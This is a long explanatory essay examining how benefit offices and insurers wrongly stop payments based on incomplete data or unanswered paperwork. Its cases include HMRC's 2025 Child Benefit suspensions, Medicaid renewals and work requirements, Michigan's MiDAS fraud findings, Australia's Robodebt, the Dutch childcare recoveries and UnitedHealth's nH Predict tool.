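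No single senior official was responsible for the scheme, and an internal audit later found that nobody had formally assessed the risks of these decisions. A cross-government board had to approve the data sharing, but HMRC did not tell the board about the changes before it gave final approval in July. HMRC considered the changes internal matters outside the board's remit.

The remaining change was accidental. The Home Office matching now covered five years of travel instead of 12 months, which the data-sharing agreement allowed. HMRC discovered the change only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants matched was about the same as in the pilot.

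A longer window gives an incomplete feed more opportunities to produce a false absence. Let q be the chance that the feed misses a return journey and n the number of trips in the window. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one false absence is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If the feed misses 1% of returns, someone who goes abroad twice a year had a 2% chance of a false absence under the one-year window, which covered 2 trips, and has a 9.6% chance under the five-year window, which covers 10. The risk is much higher for a person like Orla, who often flies home through Dublin. If the feed misses half of her returns, two trips give her a 75% chance of a false absence.

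These figures are illustrative, and HMRC saw no rise in the match rate. The matching method may have limited the effect. For example, a second flight out of the UK proves that the traveler returned from the first, so a program that uses this fact will not treat the first trip as a continuing absence. But the longer window increased the risk of another mistake seen in the rollout, in which HMRC questioned claims for children born after the supposed absence.

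### The 23,794 suspensions

HMRC opened a few hundred inquiries a week in August 2025 and expanded from mid-September. By the end of October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

Some of the people affected had never left the country. The Detail describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, and people who had booked business trips and then changed their plans. Others had flown out and come home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, which the matching didn't cover because it used only flight data. In some cases the travel record was wrong or belonged to someone else.

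The problem first surfaced in Northern Ireland, where many people use Dublin Airport and the open border made the gap in the data easy to understand. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), later told Parliament's Treasury Committee that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated there (90%) were eligible. But about 95% of all the eligible claimants whom HMRC had suspended lived elsewhere. If HMRC had left Northern Ireland out, the ineligible share across the scheme would have risen only from 39% to about 40%.

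HMRC had no direct measure of how claimants were being treated, but it counted their phone calls. In the week of September 15 it handled 132 calls, equal to 4% of open inquiries. Two weeks later it handled 1,131, or 13%. The ratio stayed at 12% or 13% for most of October and reached 19% in early November, although part of that last rise came from HMRC closing cases and opening no new ones. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not increase, so a manager watching only complaints would have seen no problem.

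HMRC realized around mid-October that it had to act, as journalists and members of Parliament also began raising cases. It still opened about 9,800 inquiries in the weeks of October 13 and October 20, roughly two-fifths of the total. If it had stopped at the end of the week when the ratio first reached 13%, it would have opened about 9,600 in total. The problem was harder to see at the time because HMRC expected more calls as it expanded, and the ratio had briefly reached 10% in August, when there were few cases.

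HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making to open inquiries, suspend payments or end claims. Staff suspended each payment by hand, following guidance, and read whatever evidence claimants sent before making a final decision. But an official who had Orla's travel match and no payroll record could not tell her from someone who had emigrated.

### How many suspensions were wrong

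The National Audit Office compared the pilot with the first rollout by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those that the payroll check cleared. The figures are from April 2026, and the auditors did not audit the underlying HMRC data.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
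| Total eligible or cleared | 1,938 (46%) | 14,156 (59%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC checked the payroll before suspending payments in the pilot, so the 527 people it cleared never lost a payment, while the 5,327 cleared in the rollout had already lost theirs. Those 5,327 make up 38% of the 14,156, which is a rough estimate of the share harmed by moving the check. The true share may be higher, because some working parents had probably proved their eligibility before staff checked the payroll. But most of the eligible families might still have been suspended if HMRC had checked the payroll first.

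The National Audit Office press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* gives a lower figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants suspended. That figure fits the 8,829 in the table and excludes claimants whom the payroll check cleared.

The 59% may be somewhat too high. From the end of October, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents, and it believes this explains why it found a smaller share ineligible than in the pilot. The National Audit Office agrees that the change probably lowered the standard of evidence, so HMRC may have accepted some ineligible claimants. HMRC also thought the simplified payroll check it used in the rollout erred in claimants' favor.

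The count of ineligible claimants is also unreliable. HMRC had found only about 1,000 claimants ineligible by the end of December, but 9,600 by the end of February, according to Marks. Between those dates, Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported that 5,600 cases were still open because the claimants had not responded to letters, calls or other contacts. HMRC deemed them to have left the country. Many claimants may therefore have been classed as ineligible because HMRC had no record of their return and then got no reply to its letter. Plenty of them had presumably emigrated, but HMRC can't tell how many from the lack of replies.

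The late decisions also made the early results misleading. Eligible people had good reason to reply quickly, so in November and December only 8% of the closed cases were ineligible. In January HMRC told Parliament that it had wrongly suspended at least 71% of the claimants, and in March it revised the figure to about 60%. By July 27, 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and found about 9,300 (39%) ineligible, with around 100 cases still open.

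### Repairs and savings

HMRC began to repair the process within two to four weeks. It trained its new staff to do a simpler payroll check, which it had thought too difficult for them, and automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also set up a dedicated phone team, apologized, and gave claimants four more weeks to send evidence.

HMRC had finished with 76% of the eligible claimants by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, which left about 1,000 eligible families waiting into the new year. It could not say how long payments took to restart on average. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress to qualify, so the total mostly measures how many people asked and could prove it, although HMRC cites the low figure as a sign that the harm was limited.

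HMRC credits the first rollout with gross savings of £60 million, or about £6,300 for each claim it expected to end. Child Benefit for one child is about £1,400 a year, so HMRC must have assumed that many of these claims would otherwise have continued for several years. That is plausible for a benefit with so little contact, but the estimated saving depends heavily on it. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year and £366 million over five years, a return of about 14 to 1. Marks now expects the five-year savings to be below the £350 million that the government announced in 2024.

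These savings did not depend on suspending payments before asking any questions. A month of Child Benefit for one child is about £117. In the pilot, 61 of every 100 claimants were ineligible, so for every 100 claimants, suspending payments a month earlier saves about £7,100 on the ineligible and withholds about £4,600 from the eligible. In the first rollout the proportions were reversed, so earlier suspension saved about £4,600 and withheld about £7,100. As with Ruth's rent, withholding a pound from a low-income family can also do more harm than overpaying a pound.

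### The restart in March 2026

HMRC resumed the checks in March 2026 and now gives claimants at least a month to reply before it suspends their payments, then another month before it ends the claim. It asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four, and claimants have been able to submit it online since April.

HMRC has also changed how it matches the data. The travel data now include ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC excludes Northern Ireland residents who traveled to Ireland. It also removes claims for children born after the absence and has moved the payroll check back to the start. Some parents who are still in the UK won't have a payroll record, because PAYE doesn't cover the self-employed and parents who live on benefits may have no job. So although a payroll record is good evidence that someone is still in the UK, HMRC would repeat the mistake it made with the travel data if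 it treated a missing record as strong evidence that they had left.

HMRC opened 50 inquiries a week at first and 100 a week from late April, with a separate team checking every case. By July 27 it had opened almost 4,100. At 100 a week it would have opened fewer than 2,000, so it must have sped up considerably. It had closed about 650, and almost half of those claimants were ineligible. The final share of ineligible claimants could well be higher, because in the first rollout HMRC decided most of the longest cases against the claimant.

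To recover some of the lost savings, HMRC is working with the Home Office on proposals that include deliberately lengthening the time window, which was previously lengthened by mistake. Marks says there would be safeguards against opening inquiries into absences before the Child Benefit award and against investigating people again for the same absence. These safeguards would prevent some of the errors seen in 2025, but they would not help someone whose return the feed had missed, and a longer window would contain more missed returns.

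The Department for Work and Pensions will soon use a different feed to check the same thing for other benefits. Its *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* announces the first notice requiring banks to flag accounts whose holders may have stayed abroad longer than the benefit rules allow. The department says a flag does not indicate wrongdoing. How useful the flags are will depend on what the banks treat as a sign of being abroad. If banks used foreign card payments, for instance, a claimant whose daughter took her card to Spain would appear to have gone there herself.

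### When the whole feed goes down

Gaps like the one that affected Orla involve scattered individuals, each of whom looks suspicious. Payers are much more willing to relax their rules during an outage, which affects everybody at once, because they know that every patient in a city didn't lose their health insurance overnight.

On February 21, 2024, a ransomware attack shut down Change Healthcare, a company owned by the US insurer UnitedHealth Group. Change Healthcare carries claims and payments between insurers, pharmacies, doctors and hospitals, and handled about 15 billion transactions a year. Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance coverage, and many hospitals could not send claims, receive payments or request prior authorization in the usual way. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, and 94% reported financial effects and 74% direct effects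 on patient care. The association represents hospitals and was asking for government help, but the scale of the disruption was not in dispute.

Without intervention, insurers following their usual rules would have denied late claims on procedural grounds and delayed treatment that needed prior authorization. CMS urged the private insurers in its programs to relax or remove prior authorization requirements and filing deadlines while the systems were down. UnitedHealth's own insurance arm suspended prior authorization for most outpatient services in its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to standard Medicare.

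CMS also paid some hospitals and doctors in advance, based on what they had billed before the attack, and deducted the advances from their later claims. This was a fail-open default with a way to get the money back. CMS advanced more than $3.2 billion and said in June 2024 that it had already recovered over 96%. Recovery was easy because these hospitals and doctors kept billing Medicare. An office that overpays a family abroad has no future claims to deduct from, so the same default would cost it more. UnitedHealth also lent providers billions of dollars, and in 2025 some medical practices complained that it was demanding repayment before they had recovered from the disruption.

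UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the attackers had used stolen login details on a remote-access portal that lacked multifactor authentication, a second step such as entering a code or approving a login. The company later estimated that the breach exposed the data of about 190 million people. Insurers and officials largely improvised the relaxed rules after the failure, and small practices had to keep paying their staff in the meantime.

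### Card payments when the bank cannot answer

When a customer pays by card, the card network asks the issuing bank whether to approve the purchase. If the bank doesn't answer within seconds, the network can decide in its place, using rules the bank set beforehand. The industry calls this stand-in processing. The bank might tell the network to approve purchases up to a certain amount, limit how many a customer can make in a day, and decline any card reported stolen. When the connection returns, the network tells the bank what it approved.

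Under the cost rule for fraud thresholds, the right decision depends on the amount. Suppose the bank would have refused 2% of the purchases made during an outage, and declining a good customer does £5 worth of harm. The network should decline a £40 purchase only if the chance of a bad payment is above 5/45, or about 11%, so at 2% it should approve. For a £2,000 purchase the threshold is 5/2,005, or about 0.25%, so it should decline. A fixed £5 is too simple, since a traveler whose card fails at a hotel late at night suffers more than that, but the calculation explains why small purchases often go through when a bank is offline.

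Fixed rules of this kind are crude, and in 2020 Visa introduced a machine-learning version that imitates each bank's past decisions. A bank can also decline everything. Payers outside the card business sometimes approve everything instead, as one Medicare contractor did until its review software worked.

Stand-in processing works only when the network detects that the bank hasn't answered. If the bank replies with an outdated balance, nothing triggers the network's backup rules. The Thai balance error of September 2025 was this kind of failure, because customers saw balances that looked current.

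### Records of deaths that did not happen

A feed may also contain an event that never took place, such as the flight that a family booked but did not board. The US Social Security Administration, which pays state pensions and disability benefits, receives more than 3 million reports of deaths a year from states, funeral homes, relatives and others. The agency said in 2025 that less than a third of 1% were wrong, which could still mean up to about 10,000 living people wrongly reported dead each year.

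When Social Security wrongly records someone as dead, it stops the person's benefits and shares its death records with other government bodies. Some banks and credit bureaus receive them too. A bank may then freeze the person's account, and the government can take back payments made after the supposed date of death. Each organization that acts on the wrong record harms the person again, even though it is following its rules.

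Offices usually write to people before stopping a payment so that they can object, but an office that wrongly believes a claimant is dead has little reason to write. The claimant may first learn of the mistake when a card is declined. To correct the record, the claimant normally has to visit a Social Security office with identification. The agency can then issue a letter confirming that the death report was a mistake, which the claimant has to show to every bank or insurer that still holds the old record. Undoing a single wrong report may take many visits and calls, because a correction at the source does not automatically reverse what other organizations have already done.

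### Insurance that pays on a measurement

Index insurance goes further and pays on the measurement alone. The insurer pays when a measurement, such as rainfall or air pressure, passes a level written into the contract, called the trigger. Nobody has to inspect the damage, as they would for ordinary insurance, so paying is quick and cheap, and nobody can inflate a claim. But the measurement may not match the loss, a problem insurers call basis risk. A policyholder can be ruined and receive nothing, or receive a payment without having suffered any loss.

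Malawi bought drought cover for the 2015–16 growing season from African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, for a premium of about $4.7 million. The agency's software used satellite estimates of rainfall to calculate how short of water the maize crop was and how many people would need help. In April 2016 the president declared a national disaster, and about 6.5 million people needed food aid. The software estimated that the drought had affected about 21,000 people, too few for a payout.

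The error was in the model's assumption about crops, not in the rainfall data. The model assumed that farmers were growing maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, but many had switched to varieties that take about 90. A dry spell that the slower maize could have survived therefore hit the faster varieties at a critical time. After fieldwork showed this, the agency corrected the assumption and ran the model again. It announced a payout of about $8.1 million in November, seven months after the president's declaration, so Malawi had lost much of the speed that is supposed to justify this kind of insurance.

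Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl in July 2024, though no such mistake was involved. The World Bank had arranged the $150 million bond that year. Investors put up the money and earn interest, but they lose some or all of it to Jamaica if the air pressure at a hurricane's center falls low enough within certain areas around the island. Lower pressure generally means a stronger storm. Beryl passed just south of Jamaica and did serious damage, but its pressure did not fall low enough in those areas to trigger a payment. In October 2025 Hurricane Melissa struck the island as a Category 5 storm, the strongest class, and the bond paid the full $150 million.

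After Beryl, Jamaica still received money from other insurance with different triggers, the usual protection against basis risk. It had no grounds for a correction like Malawi's, because the pressure readings were right and the contract did not cover damage that occurred at pressures above the trigger.

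## When a missing document or an unanswered letter ends a claim

Unlike index insurers, most payers ask claimants for information, and they often refuse a claim because they receive no reply. Such procedural denials can happen to eligible people whose records contain no mistakes.

### How silence closes a case

Dana, a hypothetical cashier, and her nine-year-old son Leo have health coverage through Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. States run Medicaid under federal rules. When the family's coverage comes up for renewal, the state's computer first looks for Dana's wages in databases the state can already use. If the data show that they both still qualify, the state renews their coverage without contacting her. Officials call this an ex parte renewal.

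If the databases don't settle it, the system sends a form with a deadline, typically 30 days away. Dana has to receive the form, understand it, find her payslips and return everything in time, and then a worker has to attach the documents to the right case. If the system finds no completed form by the deadline, it ends her coverage, much as Ruth's office would end her housing allowance.

The *Medicaid Enrollment and Unwinding Tracker* from KFF, a US health research nonprofit, lists outdated addresses and forms that people don't understand as causes of Medicaid cases being closed over missing paperwork. Someone may also throw out the form because they have insurance through a new job, or a completed form may be sitting unopened in the agency's mailroom.

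### The arithmetic of six documents

Suppose the state requires six documents from Dana, and each has a 95% chance of reaching the right file by the deadline. If the failures are independent, the chance that all six arrive on time is 0.95^6, so only about 74% of eligible people would get through. To get 95% of them through, each document would have to arrive on time about 99.1% of the time.

The 74% figure is pessimistic because it assumes that each document goes missing independently. If the same 5% of people lose every document, say because the office has their old address, then 95% get through. The real rate is probably between the two. If a reminder recovers four out of five missing documents, each document succeeds 99% of the time and 94% of eligible people get through. HMRC's 73-question Child Benefit form similarly gave families more places to fail.

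This arithmetic also affects what an office can conclude from silence. Take 1,000 people who are due for renewal, of whom 900 are still eligible. If the office asks all of them for six documents, about 238 eligible people fail. Even if all 100 ineligible people lose their coverage too, 70% of the closures hit someone eligible. Now suppose that databases clear 80% of the eligible people before any letter goes out. Only 180 of them have to send documents, about 48 fail, and the eligible share of closures drops to about a third. (The real figure would be somewhat worse, because the people whom databases can't clear tend to have irregular work and therefore messier paperwork.)

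### Medicaid renewals after 2023

During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra Medicaid money on condition that they removed almost nobody from coverage. The condition ended in spring 2023, and states then had to recheck everyone's eligibility, a process officials called the unwinding. According to KFF's *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*, states renewed coverage for over 56 million people and removed over 25 million. About 17 million of those removals, or 69%, were for procedural reasons.

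States removed 31% of the people whose renewals they completed. Procedural closures made up 69% of those removals, or about 21% of completed renewals. A state with a high procedural share can still do less damage than one with a lower share if it removes far fewer people. KFF found removal rates above 50% in five states, including Texas and Montana, and below 20% in five others, including Maine and California.

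These figures don't show how many of the 17 million were still eligible. Many had presumably found a job with insurance. Fortune (2024) reported that Alabama officials told legislators about a quarter of the people removed there were back on Medicaid within 90 days. A few of them may have lost a job in between, but most had probably been eligible all along. That count leaves out eligible people who never reapplied.

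### The fault that tested whole households

In most states, a child can qualify for Medicaid at a higher family income than an adult can. Suppose Dana gets a raise that may put her above the adult limit but leaves Leo well within the child limit. The state can renew Leo's coverage using the databases alone, but it needs more information for Dana, so it sends a form.

Many state systems ran this test once per household instead of once per person. Because the databases could not settle Dana's case, the system treated Leo's as unsettled too. If Dana didn't return the form, both lost coverage, even though the state already had the proof it needed to keep the child insured.

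A federal technology team found the fault while helping states with their systems, according to USDS's *Individual/household determinations*. In August 2023, CMS told states in *Ensuring Compliance with Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements* that the practice violated federal rules and that they had to fix it immediately. (CHIP is a related insurance program for children.) Three weeks later, CMS announced in *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* that nearly 500,000 people would get their coverage back. Becker's Payer Issues reported that 30 states had the problem, and that Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated more than 100,000 people affected. States with the problem had to pause procedural closures for the affected group unless they could ensure that no eligible person lost coverage because of it.

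The software did what its designers had specified, but the specification was unlawful, so more accurate wage data would not have helped Leo. NAMD, the association of state Medicaid directors, responded that the issue had not come up before. That is plausible, because a flaw in the closing step does little harm while states are closing almost no cases.

### Arkansas in 2018

A work requirement gives people another fact to prove, one that may change every month. Arkansas introduced a work requirement for some adults on Medicaid in June 2018. People between 30 and 49 without an exemption had to report 80 hours of work, study or volunteering each month, at first only through a website. Those who missed three months in a calendar year lost their coverage until the next January.

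About 18,000 people had lost coverage by the end of the year. For *Medicaid Work Requirements* (2019), Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three comparison states. They estimated that more than 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or qualified for an exemption. A third had not heard of it. The survey found no increase in employment. According to KFF's *A Closer Look at the Work Requirement Provisions*, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, later cited Arkansas research showing that many people didn't know about the rule or found the reporting too onerous.

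A federal judge stopped the program in March 2019 because the government had approved it without properly considering how many people would lose coverage. That ruling concerned an official's power to approve a state experiment, but in July 2025 Congress wrote a work requirement into the Medicaid statute.

### Nebraska's first months

The 2025 law applies to roughly 20 million adults, most of whom qualify under the expansion of Medicaid that began in 2014. They must work, volunteer or take part in a work program for 80 hours a month, or study at least half-time, unless they are exempt for a reason such as caring for a child under 14 or being "medically frail". Earning $580 a month, the equivalent of 80 hours at the federal minimum wage, also meets the requirement. Wage databases generally record dollars, not hours, so the income test lets a computer do much of the checking.

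Nebraska started its Medicaid work requirement on May 1, 2026, eight months before the national deadline. Databases provided enough information to decide the cases of 8 in 10 enrollees, according to CBS News' *It's the paperwork, not the work, causing enrollees to lose Medicaid*. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that 97% of the 2,449 people who kept their coverage through work or similar activities qualified by meeting the income test.

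Nebraska handled 7,280 Medicaid renewals through August, according to a KFF figure cited in TechTarget's *Neb. Medicaid work requirements yield 7% coverage losses*. It ended coverage for 533 people. The state found that 43 of them did not meet the work requirement, and the other 490 (92%) had not sent the information it asked for, according to WFTV's *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements*, an Associated Press report.

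If databases cleared 8 in 10 of those 7,280 people, about 1,460 had to send something, and a third of them lost their coverage because they didn't. That failure rate is higher than in the six-document example, although Nebraska asked for much less. When its databases can't confirm that people meet the rule or are exempt, the state lets them declare it on a form, with no supporting papers. Nebraska's interim Medicaid director, Jeremy Brunssen, told KFF Health News, which produced the CBS News story, that some people who didn't reply may have judged themselves ineligible and that others may not have known how to respond. Nobody has published a count of either group.

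KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska* found that 53% of the state's removals were procedural before the new rule. That figure is not directly comparable with the 92% because it covers people removed for any reason, while the 92% covers only those removed under the work requirement.

New applicants fared worse. Nebraska turned away 557 of 4,089 under the work requirement, or 14%, and at least 84% of those refusals were procedural. The state refused another 4,434 applicants for "any other reason", and the Georgetown center notes that this group may include more people who were refused over paperwork. Morgan Henderson, an economist at the Hilltop Institute, found about 25% fewer new enrollments than expected, although applications had not fallen nearly as much. He suspects slower processing is part of the cause, because workers have more to check and the state did not hire more of them.

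Some of the delay comes from the help line, where callers have waited up to two hours. Chalandria James, a health worker in Omaha, canceled a blood pressure appointment because she couldn't find out whether she was still insured. She was still insured, and she was exempt because she had a child under 14. Eli McCreary told Human Rights Watch (*US*, 2026) that he lost his coverage during treatment for kidney cancer. His health plan said it was because he wasn't working, but he was too ill to work. He missed an appointment with a cancer specialist while he waited to get insurance again.

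### The national deadline

The requirement takes effect in 43 states and Washington, D.C., on January 1, 2027. On November 13, 2026, CMS offered states a "hold harmless" period, which lets them run the checks until the end of June without acting on the results. During that period, nobody otherwise eligible would lose coverage or be refused it solely over the work requirement, according to Home Health Care News' *CMS Offers Option To Delay Medicaid Work Requirements For 6 Months* (2026). States have until December 11 to decide. About a dozen have said they will use the extra time, and Iowa, which planned to start on December 1, has said it won't. A state that takes the option could follow up with a sample of people who don't reply and learn how many were eligible, which isn't known for either the unwinding or Nebraska.

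Montana began ending coverage under its Medicaid work requirements in October. In early December it still had no figures on how many people had lost coverage, according to Marketplace's *Montana enacted Medicaid work requirements in October. Here's how it's going* (2026). About 71,000 people are subject to the requirements. In June, Bethany Zulick, a substitute teacher studying for a degree, received a letter that told her to prove compliance at her next renewal, in the spring, but further down told her to send paperwork within 30 days. The state says it has since made the letters clearer. Bolton, in *Angst follows Montana’s early rollout of Medicaid work rules*, also reports that the state had filled only about 20 of the 59 jobs it had planned for the rollout.

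Nearly every state plans to add data sources so that fewer people need to send documents. TechTarget's *How are states preparing for Medicaid work requirements?* lists student enrollment, veterans' benefit and prison records as examples. To identify people who are medically frail, 32 states intend to search Medicaid claims for evidence of serious illness. This works for someone who has been seeing doctors through Medicaid, but a new applicant who couldn't afford a doctor has no claims to search. Treating that lack of claims as a sign of good health would repeat the mistake HMRC made with missing flights.

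That applicant may not have a doctor's letter either. Federal rules let states accept a person's own word on frailty for the first year, but Boston 25 News' *As work requirements kick in for Medicaid* names six states that refuse to: Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, New Hampshire, North Carolina and Ohio. Every state must ask for formal verification from January 2028, so Nebraska's first results come from an easier version of the rule than people will eventually face. CMS had also narrowed the definition of frailty to conditions that "significantly impair" the ability to work. In November, Chicago Crusader's *Court blocks Medicaid rule challenged by Raoul* reported that a federal court in Massachusetts had struck down that wording.

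The CBO expects the requirement to save the federal government $326 billion over ten years and to leave about 5 million more people uninsured by 2034. It had earlier concluded that such a rule would not meaningfully raise the number of enrollees who work. The savings must therefore come mostly from people who lose Medicaid or never get it, and the forecast does not depend on whether they were ineligible or failed to reply.

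### Michigan's fraud findings

Medicaid closures stop future coverage, whereas Michigan's unemployment agency treated a failure to reply as grounds for accusing people of a past offense. In October 2013 the agency switched on MiDAS, a system that compared what claimants had reported earning with what employers had reported paying. MiDAS used fixed rules, with no machine learning.

Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread a quarter's pay evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who earned wages in January, lost the job in February and then claimed benefits would appear to have been earning while unemployed. The system sent such people a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information, and gave them ten days to answer. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when they found new work. If they didn't answer, or if their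 answer matched a pattern in the rules, MiDAS issued a finding of fraud.

The penalty was four times the amount overpaid. If the system wrongly found that a man had been overpaid $2,100, he would owe $10,500 in repayment and penalty before interest, and the state could take it from his wages and tax refunds.

Claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency later reviewed its own findings. Of 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, about 85% were wrong. Where staff had some part in the decision, 44% of 22,589 were wrong. Together that is about 44,000 false findings. (A widely quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 of the fully automated cases.)

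The agency had refunded about $21 million by 2017. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process, and the state then settled for $20 million. The practice was legally flawed from the start because Michigan law defined this kind of fraud as intentional, and an unanswered questionnaire is not evidence of intent.

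### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, made the averaging mistake with a whole year's income. Under a scheme that began in 2015 and became known as Robodebt, it took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had declared each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference. If the person gave no adequate answer, Centrelink used the average to calculate a debt, and it often added a 10% penalty.

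Suppose Mia spends 13 fortnights out of work and on benefits, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the average makes it look as if Centrelink overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work. The system then bills her for A$5,850 that she doesn't owe. Averaging would be accurate for someone with steady pay all year, but people who spend half the year on unemployment benefits seldom have steady pay.

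Before Robodebt, Centrelink staff asked employers for payslips when the records disagreed. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes for income earned five or more years earlier. If a recipient has a 98% chance of finding each of 26 old payslips, the chance of finding them all is 59%.

By law, the benefit depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, and an annual average was not evidence of that. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that debts based on averages might not be lawful. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, so no higher court tested the method, and Centrelink kept using it. The government conceded only in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, when the Federal Court declared her debt invalid.

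According to a 2021 Federal Court judgment, the government unlawfully demanded A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and about 381,000 of them paid a total of A$751 million. The government refunded the money and canceled the remaining debts. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in a settlement, which the court approved in the same judgment. In September 2025, after a royal commission condemned the scheme, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval.

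### The Dutch childcare recoveries

The Dutch tax administration paid childcare benefit in advance, and parents had to cover part of the cost themselves. If they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, officials reclaimed the benefit for the whole year, even if the parents had answered every letter.

Suppose a family has childcare costs of €12,000, receives a benefit of €10,000 and must pay the remaining €2,000. If the parents have receipts for only €1,700 of their share, they have proved 97.5% of the cost. Under a proportional rule, they would keep €9,750 of the benefit and repay €250. In such cases the tax administration reclaimed the full €10,000. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros after several years of this, and officials often refused a payment plan to parents they considered seriously at fault.

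A machine-learning model helped officials choose which applications to check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data. But the all-or-nothing recovery came from the administration's reading of the statute, and it would have ruined families even if officials had picked them at random.

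For years, the country's highest administrative court repeatedly upheld that reading as lawful. In October 2019 it reversed itself and held that the statute allowed proportional recovery. The national ombudsman had already criticized the treatment of more than 200 families in 2017, and lawyers, journalists and members of parliament kept pressing the issue. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry found that parents had suffered unprecedented injustice, and it blamed lawmakers and the courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned the following month.

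Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. By 2025, roughly 70,000 parents had asked for a review, and officials had recognized more than 40,000 as victims. Each recognized parent is entitled to at least €30,000, so the minimum payments total more than €1.2 billion, excluding compensation for larger losses.

### Paying without proof

Supporters of strict documentation argue that a payer can't pay unproven claims. Boston 25 News quotes Darin Chappell, a Missouri state representative, saying that people "tend to lie about such things". Jonathan Ingram of the Foundation for Government Accountability, a conservative group, calls taking people's word "fraud-by-design". False declarations carry criminal penalties, but prosecutions are rare.

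If ignoring a letter never had consequences, ineligible people would do best to ignore it. DWP's high overpayment rate for Universal Credit also suggests that people don't always report changes in their circumstances. A payer therefore has to be able to act at some stage when a claimant doesn't reply.

Whether an office should close a case when someone doesn't reply depends on how likely a silent person is to be ineligible. In the example of 1,000 renewals, the office that wrote to everybody closed 238 eligible cases and 100 ineligible ones. Under the rule for fraud screens, those closures do more good than harm only if a wrongful closure does less than about 0.42 times the damage of a wrongful payment. With the database check first, the office closed 48 eligible cases and 100 ineligible ones, and the threshold rose to about twice the damage. An office that has already searched its own records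 therefore has a much stronger case for closing cases when people don't reply.

The argument from proof is also much weaker for money already paid. An office that has no payslip can fairly treat a person's income as unproved, which may be enough to stop the next payment. To reclaim last year's payments, it needs evidence that they were wrong, and to impose a fraud penalty, it needs evidence that the person meant to deceive. Centrelink and the Michigan agency had neither kind of evidence for most of the people they pursued. The Dutch tax administration at least had a real gap in the receipts, but refusing to subsidize an unproved €300 doesn't require taking back the €9,750 that the other receipts supported.

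## How software decides that care is not medically necessary

An insurer may have every document it asked for and still refuse coverage because it considers the care not medically necessary. US law bars Medicare from paying for treatment that is not "reasonable and necessary". CMS and its regional contractors have turned this phrase into written criteria for many treatments. The criteria for a spinal injection, for example, include how many weeks of pain the patient must have had.

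UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need care. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot that began in January 2026, private companies instead use software to check treatment requests against the written criteria.

### Predicting a discharge date

Walter, a hypothetical 84-year-old with a Medicare Advantage plan, breaks his hip. After surgery he moves to a skilled nursing facility for nursing and physical therapy. Traditional Medicare pays for up to 100 days there as long as the patient needs skilled care every day, and Medicare Advantage plans must follow the same coverage rules. Those rules don't include a typical length of stay.

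The fullest public description of nH Predict comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, which bought the tool's developer, naviHealth, for $2.5 billion in 2020. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) draws on investigations by the health news site STAT and on a naviHealth presentation. According to the plaintiffs, the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million. It then estimates the patient's medical needs and length of stay, and gives a target discharge date. If it predicts that the patient needs no facility care, the plaintiffs say, it recommends refusing prior authorization.

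For Walter, the estimate might be 15 days. The public descriptions don't show how the tool weighs its inputs, or whether its estimate is a mean, a median or something else. It also isn't clear whether staff see a range. A range would matter because staff would plan differently for a patient likely to need 13 to 17 days than for one with a one-in-ten chance of needing seven weeks.

### Why a typical stay fails as a limit

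Suppose ten past patients match Walter on everything the tool records, and that they needed 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 19, 24, 33 and 53 days of care. The median is 15 days. The mean is 20, because the longest stays pull it up. If an insurer stops paying on a fixed day, these patients lose some of the 200 days of care they need between them:

| Payment stops after | Patients who need longer | Days of needed care lost |
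|---|---|---|
| 15 days (median) | 5 | 70 |
| 20 days (mean) | 3 | 50 |
| 33 days (enough for nine in ten) | 1 | 20 |

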